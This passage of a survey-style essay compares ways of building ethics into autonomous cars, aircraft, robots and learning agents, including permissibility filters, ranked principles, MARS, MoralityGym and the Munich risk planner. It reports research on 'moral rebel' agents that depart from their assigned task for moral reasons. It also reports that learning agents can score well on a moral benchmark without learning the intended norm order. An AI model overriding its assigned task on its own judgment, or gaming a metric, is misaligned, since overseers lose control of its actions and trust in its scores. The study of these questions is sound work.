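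The third condition is an odd one to apply to a machine because it depends on what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose using their test as a layer over an existing system of any design, as long as that system exposes the necessary parameters, including its intentions. A car's intentions are the goals its engineers wrote. If they list "avoid the pedestrian" as a goal and "hit the cyclist" as a predicted effect, the car automatically meets the condition. The condition could still block a system whose goals include the harm itself, such as a weapon, but it would probably rule out few of a car's actions.

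### Universal law as a test

Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law permits you to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns the formula into a program that searches for a contradiction. The program assumes that everyone with the same purpose takes the same kind of action, and that the agent acts on the maxim in that world. It then checks whether these assumptions contradict each other. On Olson's reading, they do if the action would no longer achieve its purpose.

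In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Jan would not give Karli the money. Karli would have to will both that her promise works and that it does not, so the maxim is impermissible. Murdering a rival to get a secure job fails in a similar way, because someone else who wanted the job would murder Karli. Never helping anyone, in order to have more leisure, fails for a different reason. People need help at some point to stay alive, and Karli has to be alive to pursue leisure.

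The test's result depends on the purpose of an act, so the same physical act can pass in one case and fail in another. Cutting someone to murder them fails, but a surgeon's cut to save a willing patient passes, even without a written exception for surgery.

The proofs depend on background facts that Olson supplies. One is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. This is too strong, since promising survives a fair amount of lying, and Olson notes that the logic would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express the real situation. Without this fact, the contradiction disappears and the test permits the false promise. The test may also permit the murder if the maxim describes it, accurately but misleadingly, as destroying a collection of cells.

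Olson adds a default that any maxim the system cannot prove permissible is impermissible. If a car's program ran out of time before settling whether an option was permissible, it would have to reject that option, and if this happened with every option, it would have none left.

The maxim "I will swerve into the cycle lane in order to avoid a pedestrian" seems to pass the test, because swerving would still avoid pedestrians if every driver did it. The test is good at detecting actions that work only because other people refrain from them, but endangering a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian doesn't depend on other drivers' restraint. So both general principles can permit the option that the simple steering rule removes. Choosing the principle is itself a moral decision that has to be made outside the logic.

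### Rules written for known outcomes

All these tests are easiest to apply when the system knows what will happen. Baum and colleagues intend their principles to refer to the actual state of the world, even if the system doesn't know it. Their hospital robot must answer a high-priority request. It must recharge if the request has low priority and answering would leave it without enough power to get back. Otherwise it may do either. But the designers hide the priority from the robot, because patients might otherwise label every request urgent. The robot has only probabilities, so it cannot use these principles to remove the forbidden options.

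The same difficulty arises with a car. The rule "do not injure a bystander" would clearly forbid C if it were certain to hurt the cyclist, but the risk is 0.15. If the rule forbids any chance of injury, it forbids almost all driving. If it applies only above a limit, risks under the limit can accumulate. Ten independent manoeuvres that each carry a 0.09 risk would all pass a limit of 0.10, yet the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Logicians have not given much help with this problem. *Strength Factors* (2017), which adds uncertainty to the family of logics that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used, reports very little earlier work on uncertainty in such systems.

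Baum and colleagues respond by combining the filter with the choice. For every possible state of the world, the system finds the principles that apply and multiplies each principle's weight by the probability of that state. It adds the result to the score of every option that the principle permits. It then adds each option's expected utility to its score and chooses the option with the highest total.

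Suppose there is a 10% chance that a request is for resuscitation and a 90% chance that it is trivial and the battery is low. If the principle about emergencies has a weight of 50 and the one about recharging has a weight of 10, answering scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and recharging scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot goes to recharge, and in one out of ten such cases it fails to answer a patient who needs resuscitation.

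Interlocking prevents a tiny difference in moral support from excluding a far more useful option. But Baum and colleagues admit that it also makes it nearly impossible to guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue. They accept this for many uses, but for autonomous weapons and trading systems they want the filter to override everything else, even if the system sometimes stops. This seems right for a weapon, which can usually hold its fire. A car in an emergency has no equivalent way of stopping, so a hard filter needs one of the remedies for an empty set of permitted options.

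### Ethics as a separate module

Running the filter first also keeps the moral rules separate from the rest of the software. Jahn, Muskalla, Baum and colleagues (2026) defend this separation in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their design, GRACE, has a moral module that works out which types of action are permissible, a decision module that pursues the goal within those limits, and a guard that blocks anything else. They object to systems that mix goals and moral limits in one policy, because engineers cannot test the moral part separately and users cannot see or contest it. A human overseer or committee can tell GRACE that an action was wrong, why it was wrong, and what the system should have done.

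Connecting the modules is difficult because moral rules use descriptions such as "respect privacy" or "do not endanger a bystander", while the decision module produces words or steering commands. The system has to determine whether a given steering command counts as endangering a bystander. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this is not trivial when outcomes are uncertain. Their main illustration is an imagined AI therapist, and they leave empirical evaluation to future work.

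Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers and reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that ethical concerns cannot be handled in a separate module, because they arise throughout ordinary engineering work. A coding agent that adds a feature may also decide how long the software keeps personal data, and a developer may approve the change without noticing. They are writing about software development, but designing self-driving cars involves similar hidden choices. Which manoeuvres a planner samples and how severe it rates an older person's injuries both affect who gets hurt, and both are decided before the filter is applied.

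The two positions are more compatible than they look. A separate module can reliably block the actions its rules describe, and engineers can verify that it does. But it cannot correct moral choices made elsewhere in the system, so a verified module is not evidence that the whole car behaves well.

### What a filter costs in a rescue task

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) also reject a standalone module and build moral checks into the agent's planning as it acts. A "moral rebel" is an agent that departs from its assigned task for moral reasons. Their experiment measures what happens when designers add a prohibition, and then a commitment, to the same agent.

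The task is a simulated rescue on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, each four cells by four. A user assigns one victim to the agent. The agent has to reach that victim within 45 time units and then deliver them to a safe haven. It can carry two people, and it may consider collecting another victim within five cells of its position. Entering a hazard cell breaks a rule. The researchers compared five architectures:

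- The amoral agent goes for the assigned victim and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent also collects others whenever this raises its utility score.
- The deontic agent goes for the assigned victim but avoids hazards.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids hazards and collects others.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes at most one extra rescue, and only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

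Each architecture ran on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In the first, entering a hazard cell took six time units and entering an ordinary cell took one. The deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent, because its rule kept it out of the slow hazard cells.

In the second condition, hazard cells took no extra time, so breaking the rule had no practical disadvantage. The results separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the terrain.

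| Architecture | Avoids hazards | Collects others | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100.0% |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | yes | no | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The deontic agent missed about 19 of every 100 assigned rescues because it obeyed the rule. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so the assigned victim was probably often inside one, where the rule prevented the rescue. If so, these failures resemble the empty-set problem, because the rule removed every way of doing the job.

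The utilitarian-deontic agent never broke the rule, but it failed almost half of its assigned victims. Its utility score adds 50 points for carrying someone and subtracts one for each unit of time, so collecting a victim five cells away adds about 45 points. The calculation stops at the pickup, so it omits the assigned victim's later death. Dennis and colleagues found the same weakness in their consequence engine, which simulated only one action ahead.

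The dutiful agent's extra check corrects this, and the agent also rescued more people in total, an average of 1.54 per scenario against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the dutiful agent has the best overall balance. That conclusion depends on how much the hazard rule matters. If the rule exists to stop the rescue vehicle from becoming another casualty, losing some assigned victims may be justified. If entering a hazard has no bad consequences, as in the second condition, it is hard to see what the rule protects.

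## Ranking options by ordered principles

A permissibility filter can leave a system with no options. Ranking options by the principles they break avoids this, because some option is always least bad. The ranking needs an ethical policy, which is a finite set of principles ordered by how grave it is to break them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, require the order to be total, so for any two principles the designer has to decide which is graver to break or declare them equally grave.

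### An aircraft that has to land

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built such a policy into prototype software for an unmanned aircraft. The software normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that pilots follow. If it has no such plan, or the plan isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might break, and the software selects the best plan under the policy.

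The general policy ranks harming people as the gravest wrong, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These principles are too abstract to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The designers therefore write a specific policy for each phase of flight and rank its principles, with higher numbers for graver wrongs.

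To compare two plans, the software finds the highest rank at which they break different numbers of principles and puts the plan that breaks fewer first. Lower ranks don't affect the order. This is called a lexicographic ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. The table shows which principles each landing might break.

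| Landing site | Hit people (5) | Damage critical infrastructure (4) | Hit objects on the ground (3) | Fly below 500 feet (2) | Damage the aircraft (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field with power lines | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Field with people | ✗ | | | ✗ | |
| Empty public road | | ✗ | | ✗ | |

The field with people loses at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the road wins at rank 3. Counting broken principles would not have separated the road from the field with people, since landing on either breaks two.

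The software records only whether a plan breaks a principle, not how badly. The result also depends on how finely the designers divide their principles. Dennis and Fisher retell the scenario with only the four general principles. In that version, the plans for the road and the power-line field tie because both break only "do not damage property".

### What the proof covers

In a second scenario, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The software turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing also risks hitting an aircraft, breaks the 500-foot rule, and might hit objects on the ground. The software turns left, and when that fails it returns to base.

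Dennis and colleagues verified this scenario by model checking. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the check covered every order in which the software might try the plans. They proved that whenever the chosen plan broke a principle, all the untried plans broke one at least as serious. The proof consisted of four properties, and checking each one took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

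The four properties do not test the tie-breaking. A program that preferred the emergency landing to returning to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk a collision with another aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the software always selects the best plan. The later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the prototype, programmers wrote the planner's output by hand for each scenario. If a real planner failed to notice people in a field, the agent could believe the field was empty and land the aircraft among them while still following its policy.

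The proof also does not establish that the order is right. In a third scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards a manned aircraft. With the ranks given in the text, it turns left. But the printed code for this scenario reverses the four ranks, so damaging the unmanned aircraft is the worst wrong and hitting the manned one is the least serious. This is probably a mistake, since the code for the intruder scenario has its ranks in the correct order. A program that used the reversed ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a proof could still show that it obeyed its policy.

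Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of check, in which designers run scenarios where they already know what the system should do. For the emergency landing, they checked every combination of sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Such a test would catch a reversed order, but only in the situations the designers included.

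They also argue that getting the affected people to approve the rules is not enough. They had programmed a smart home to turn on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety +10. Since people needed the lights to get out, the program treated using electricity as a forbidden means and would not evacuate the house. Each value looked reasonable, and even the designers hadn't foreseen the result.

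Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the aircraft method assumes a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, because the method is meant to choose among several. The objection about context is fair, since Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every context and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith have since combined deontic logic with formal verification in a way that allows for changes in context, and they demonstrated it on an autonomous aircraft. The general approach also applies beyond aircraft. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, starts with a rule that orders conflicting moral rules and derives a set of properties from it. An agent whose behaviour satisfies these properties follows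 the ordering rule.

### How the order settles the driving case

Suppose the car in the invented case has three principles, with the gravest first:

1. Do not redirect harm to an uninvolved person.
2. Leave nobody at a risk above 0.25.
3. Do not put the passenger at a risk above 0.10.

Swerving into the cycle lane (C) breaks the first principle, because it endangers the cyclist. Braking (A) breaks the second, because it leaves the pedestrian at 0.30. Hitting the barrier (B) breaks the third, because it puts the passenger at 0.20. The car chooses B, because B breaks the least serious principle. If the designers swap the last two principles, the car brakes towards the pedestrian to protect its passenger. If they move the first principle to the bottom, the car chooses C.

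The outcome here depends on the order of the principles and, as with the filter, on their wording. If the passenger also counts as an uninvolved person, B also breaks the first principle, and A wins whatever the order of the last two. If the designers raise the limit in the second principle from 0.25 to 0.30, A breaks no principle and wins under every order. A public debate about whether passengers or pedestrians should come first would not cover either decision.

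### Strict priority or a weighted sum

The main alternative to a lexicographic ranking is a weighted sum. The designer gives each wrong a number, and the system adds up the numbers for each option and chooses the option with the lowest total. Many small wrongs can therefore outweigh a grave one. If hitting a person counts as 100 and damaging a piece of property counts as 1, damaging 101 pieces of property is worse than hitting one person. In a lexicographic ranking, no amount of property damage can outweigh hitting a person.

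The lexicographic ranking has the disadvantage of ignoring any gain on a lower principle once the options differ on a higher one. Suppose the car has a fourth option, D, of edging into the cycle lane while the cyclist is still far away. D exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.001 and the pedestrian and the passenger to 0.02 each, for a total of 0.041 expected injuries, compared with 0.22 for B. But D still redirects some harm to an uninvolved person, so under the original order the car hits the barrier. Minimizing a weighted sum of injuries would lead to D unless the cyclist's injury were weighted more than 180 times as heavily as anyone else's.

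The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a more general form of this problem, in which tiny probabilities of very high stakes dominate moral decisions. A lexicographic ranking of risks is especially vulnerable because any difference in the highest-priority risk, however small, overrides everything else. The designers could apply the first principle only to risks above 0.01, in which case D would violate no principle and win. However, any threshold creates a sharp boundary. The second principle, for example, treats a risk of 0.251 as a violation but ignores one of 0.249.

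A weighted sum can also imitate a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. Nallur describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself. Breaking the first law carried the largest penalty and breaking the third the smallest. Nallur warns that a small change in the code, even a typo, could reverse the robot's priorities. The reversed ranks in the runway code suggest that explicit rankings have the same weakness, although a short ranked list is probably easier to proofread than a set of utility functions.

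### Mixing the two in MARS

In *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, Badea (2022) presents the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which ranks actions by the values they promote or demote. A value can be anything that matters morally in the situation, including a duty, a consequence or a virtue. The designer sorts the values into layers called strata, in order of priority. Each action scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it demotes and 0 on a value it doesn't affect. The additive version of MARS adds up each action's scores in the top stratum and uses the next stratum only to break a tie.

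In Badea's example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. He could take some without asking from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic.

| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top stratum by itself, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top stratum. The two lives cancel out, leaving each action with a total of 0, so property in the second stratum decides the choice and he leaves the insulin.

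Property oddly settles a question of life and death here because the scoring is coarse. Hal urgently needs the insulin, while Carla may have more or be able to replace it, yet both lives count as a full point. Badea allows scores to vary by degree. If the effect on Carla's life were only 0.3 either way, taking the insulin would score 0.7 in the top stratum and leaving it would score −0.7, so the egalitarian Hal would take it.

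Badea contrasts MARS with the aircraft policy because MARS doesn't need a total order over values. But the aircraft policy also allows ties (two principles in the intruder scenario share rank 2), so the two differ less than this suggests. More usefully, MARS lets designers weight values within a stratum. In the driving case, they could keep the first principle in the top stratum and put the two risk limits together below it. If each broken principle scores −1, A and B tie, and MARS returns both as preferred. If the general limit has twice the weight of the passenger's limit, MARS returns only B.

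Badea reports that MARS can reproduce the results of several earlier systems when someone selects a suitable evaluation model. This shows that MARS is flexible, but it isn't evidence that any of those results are right, because a designer can also adjust the strata and weights until MARS produces the answer they prefer.

### Can a learning agent follow an order?

In these systems, a program applies the order directly to a list of options. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to discover a course of action itself, and it may never learn the order. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 98 trolley-style scenarios. The agent moves around a grid and can push people, animals and robots or pull levers that divert trolleys. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal, and loses 1 point for every time step and 100 if it is harmed. A separate moral score measures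 how well it follows a "morality chain", a strictly ordered list of norms.

The score for each norm runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. Rosen and colleagues choose the weights so that the smallest difference they consider significant on a higher norm outweighs any combination of differences on lower norms. If β is that smallest difference, the lowest norm has weight 1 and each higher norm has weight (sum of the lower weights + 1)/β. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. Adding a third norm raises the top weight to 20,200.

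In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push one bystander in front of it to save the five. The formula gives these scores for the two possible orders of "avoid personal harm" and "minimise harm":

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm first | Minimising harm first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
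| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both orders rank the actions as intended. But when avoiding personal harm comes first, saving two lives by diverting the trolley raises the score by only 0.002. An agent could ignore the second norm and still get an almost perfect score, so anyone using the benchmark should also check each norm separately.

Rosen and colleagues compared four learning agents and one that acted at random. The standard algorithm PPO trained on the task reward alone, while "shaped" PPO trained on the reward minus a moral cost. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO tried to maximise the reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. The table shows five of the 14 published combinations of chain and scenario.

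| Chain and scenario | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise harm: standard switch | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Minimise harm: "Switch7" (several levers) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Minimise harm and protect self: switch with self-sacrifice | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.667 | 0.818 | 0.278 |
| Avoid personal harm first: standard push | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 | 0.508 |
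| Avoid personal harm first and protect self: push or switch with self-sacrifice | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

Shaped PPO had the highest score in all 14 combinations, which is not very surprising because its moral cost used the same weights as the test. More worryingly, random actions beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 combinations, even though PPO-Lagrangian was supposed to limit moral cost. Random actions also scored 0.955 in the last scenario in the table, above CPO, so an agent can score high without having learned the order.

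When the chain of norms included protecting the agent itself, CPO and shaped PPO scored close to perfectly on protecting humans but poorly on protecting themselves. Plain PPO did the reverse, presumably because it lost 100 points for being harmed and none for harming others. Rosen and colleagues mention learning methods that enforce strict priorities directly, but didn't test any.

### Orders that shift or run in a circle

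The order of principles may also change with the situation. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a large language model's priorities as a graph. Each value or instruction is a node, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model prioritises the first when the two conflict. The arrows can change with the user, the conversation so far, the time or outside information. For example, the model may put creativity above factual accuracy when helping a novelist, but do the reverse for a researcher.

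The aircraft policy can handle this kind of change because it has a separate order for each phase of flight. A cycle is harder to handle. If a model favours value 1 over value 2, value 2 over value 3, and value 3 over value 1, no value comes first. A car with these preferences that compared values 1 and 2, then compared the preferred one with value 3, would choose value 3. If it started with values 2 and 3, it would choose value 1. The outcome would depend on the sequence of comparisons, which has no moral significance.

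A total order has no cycles by definition, and a short program can check a written policy for cycles before anyone uses it. Tang and colleagues are concerned with priorities a model has learned from its training data, so there is no written order to check. They didn't measure how often real models have cyclic priorities.

### Values with no common ranking

Some philosophers object that certain values cannot be ranked against each other. Tang and colleagues describe a city that can afford either to upgrade a hospital for an underserved population or to restore a polluted river that supplies its water and is a cultural landmark. They consider many such conflicts "philosophically irreducible", because different people and cultures can reach different valid conclusions.

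Calling the two projects equal doesn't answer the objection. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better hospital car park, should make it the better choice. Yet many people who cannot choose between the projects still couldn't choose after that improvement. This suggests that they see the projects as unranked rather than tied, so an order that permits ties cannot represent every case. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their strict chains, which cannot represent tragic dilemmas where conflicting norms have equal force.

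One reply is to leave some principles unranked against each other. Dennis and colleagues consider this for an aircraft in two overlapping contexts, where one policy ranks the first principle below the second and the other ranks it below a third. Neither policy ranks the second against the third. They accept that plan selection would need to be extended to handle this, and leave that to future work. A partial order can still be useful. If the car's designers rank its first principle above the other two but don't rank those two against each other, the car can reject C, because A and B both avoid the most serious wrong. It then needs some other way to choose between A and B, such as a fixed default or a random draw.

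Another reply is to stop looking for a single scale. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues point out that utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics each need their own representation of the situation, and they study planning in which one or more such theories evaluate the outcomes. When the theories disagree, the planner still has to act, so it needs a rule for settling the conflict. People can dispute that rule just as they dispute an order of principles.

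Tang and colleagues ask whether a language model should refuse to answer, present several perspectives or let its user set the priorities in advance. An adviser to the city council could do any of these, but an autonomous car could use only the third. Pedestrians and cyclists would have good reason to object if the passenger set the priorities.

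## Ranking driving manoeuvres by risk

A driving planner can rank manoeuvres by the risk each one poses to each person, instead of by the principles they break. The planner can calculate risk at every moment of a journey, so it doesn't need a separate procedure for dilemmas.

### Whether trolley cases matter for cars

Some engineers deny that a well-designed car will ever face a dilemma. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He says that, in theory, a self-driving car could never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident.

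This is hard to accept without qualification, because that January a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Lautier reports in *Un robotaxi Waymo renverse un enfant* that the car was travelling at about 27 km/h, below the 40 km/h limit. It braked hard as soon as the child came into view and had slowed to under 10 km/h when it hit the child, who had minor injuries. So a car cannot always prevent an accident. But nothing in Lautier's account suggests that the car had to choose between victims, and Twohig may still be right that such choices hardly ever arise.

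The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues more carefully for the same objection that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the crash, and that at higher speeds it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. He and another critic, Roff, would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility.

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez object that the dilemma approach treats a political question as a moral one. They define a moral question as one about what I should do, given other people's interests, and a political question as one about what we should do, given our ends and the means available. Suppose someone who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of a car's safety features. Whether that person should pay is a moral question, but whether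 the law should allow it is a political one. They also classify the choice of values for a car's software as a political question.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases would be useful even if no car ever faced one. He compares them to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other in many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case leaves out most of the detail to test whether one property of an action affects its permissibility.

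In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the car brakes, he will hit and kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but save them. A car designed only to minimise harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, probably the difference between causing harm and allowing it.

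Critics also point out that trolley cases have known outcomes, while real collisions involve risk. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car picks the action with the highest expected utility:

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is a way the world might be (for example, the pedestrian steps out), cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what would then happen. Calculating expected utility requires u, which trolley cases help to settle.

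This reply works well for questions about outcomes but less well for questions about the fairness of risks. One manoeuvre might expose one person to a 0.10 risk of injury, and another might expose two people to a risk of 0.05 each, with no chance of injuring both. Both manoeuvres have 0.10 expected injuries and injure at most one person. The victims in a trolley case are known in advance, so the case cannot test whether spreading the risk is better.

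Cars already distribute risk among road users in normal traffic. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-lane road, leaving an extra half-metre of space makes the cyclist safer but moves the passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Waiting behind the cyclist is safer for both but takes longer. A planner with no rule for distributing risk still does so when it positions the car in the lane.

### Scoring a trajectory

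At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that makes this distribution explicit (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). They worry that manufacturers have a commercial reason to do otherwise, because passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs.

For each sampled trajectory, the planner calculates a risk for every road user at every moment:

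R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get p, a neural network predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user and a normal distribution around it. The planner then works out how likely the car's planned position is to overlap with theirs.

The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the formula is

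Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s, so one collision produces two very different harms. The planner converts each Δv into a harm value with

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

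Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. c_area depends on where the impact occurs. H is in effect the probability of a serious injury if the collision happens. The model leaves out property damage. It also leaves out age and gender, which keeps it close to the German rules on personal characteristics.

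For each trajectory, the planner uses the highest risk a person faces at any moment as that person's single risk value, because risks at successive moments are not independent and cannot simply be combined as if they were. This is quick to calculate, but it ignores how long the danger lasts. Passing close to a cyclist for three seconds can score the same as passing equally close for half a second.

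### The Munich algorithm

The planner next sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. To reach the highest level, a trajectory must be drivable, free of predicted collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk. The planner considers only the trajectories in the highest level that contains any. The risk limit therefore works like a permissibility filter, except that the planner relaxes it when no trajectory passes, so the car always has an option. Among valid trajectories, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, discomfort and slow progress towards the destination. If no trajectory is valid, it minimises the risk penalty alone.

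Four further principles make up the risk cost. With n people, their formulas are:

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the average risk per person. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle.
- **Equal treatment:** J_E is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
- **Protection of the worst-off:** J_M = (max H)^γ, with γ ≥ 1. This is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
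- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1. A higher rᵢ means that person i is more responsible for the danger.

The risk cost is then

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight. The last term reduces the importance of risks to people who caused the danger. The published equation has J_B in place of J_R there, which would cancel the total-risk term, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.

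More importantly, the formula for J_B divides by the number of people, n, but the printed formula for J_R does not. With three people, anyone with a responsibility above one third would then get a negative weight in these two terms, so the terms would reward the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule this out, so the calculations below also divide J_R by n, which prevents it.

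The worst-off term is also peculiar because it ignores probability. The exponent γ is meant to compensate by shrinking it, but has little effect on the worst harms. With γ = 2, a harm of 0.5 falls to 0.25, while a harm of 0.95 falls only to about 0.90. A very unlikely but severe collision can therefore still carry a lot of weight.

### The driving case

Because H is a probability of serious injury, p × H is the overall probability that a person is seriously injured. The table for the invented case lists this probability, so the Munich formulas apply directly to its values.

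| Option | Total risk | Highest individual risk | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: brake in lane | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| B: swerve into the barrier | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.207 |
| C: swerve into the cycle lane | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.150 |

Option C is best on every measure in the table. It has the lowest total, leaves the most endangered person at the lowest risk, and spreads the risk most evenly. The worst-off term adds the same amount to each option if the three possible collisions would be equally harmful. The car would still choose C under the 0.10 limit that left the permissibility filter with no options.

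The Munich planner thus picks the option that the steering rule removed, because these terms measure only how much risk each person would bear. They can't reflect the fact that the cyclist was safe until the car turned towards her.

Protecting the passenger first only rules out B, where the passenger's risk is 0.20. The passenger's risk is 0.02 in both A and C, so the designers would still need another rule to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist.

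Responsibility can change the ranking. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out illegally and the planner uses only the total-risk and responsibility terms. Once the pedestrian's r exceeds about 0.46, A ranks above C and the car brakes towards the pedestrian. The planner also gives every motorised road user a small responsibility because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. If this applies to the car's own passenger and no one else, an r of 0.2 is enough to rank B first.

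### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were written by hand to create dangerous situations. The researchers compared this "ethical" planner, which weighted all its principles equally, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that didn't consider risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

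Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison covers the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both risk-based planners produced lower risks for everyone than the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants because collisions injure them more severely.

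The simulated accidents are weaker evidence. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in the risk model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the ethical planner reduces risk to other people by its own estimates, but does not show how many injuries it would prevent.

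Computing speed does not seem to be an obstacle. Geisslinger told the science magazine Cosmos that the algorithm chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second.

### Claims of different strength

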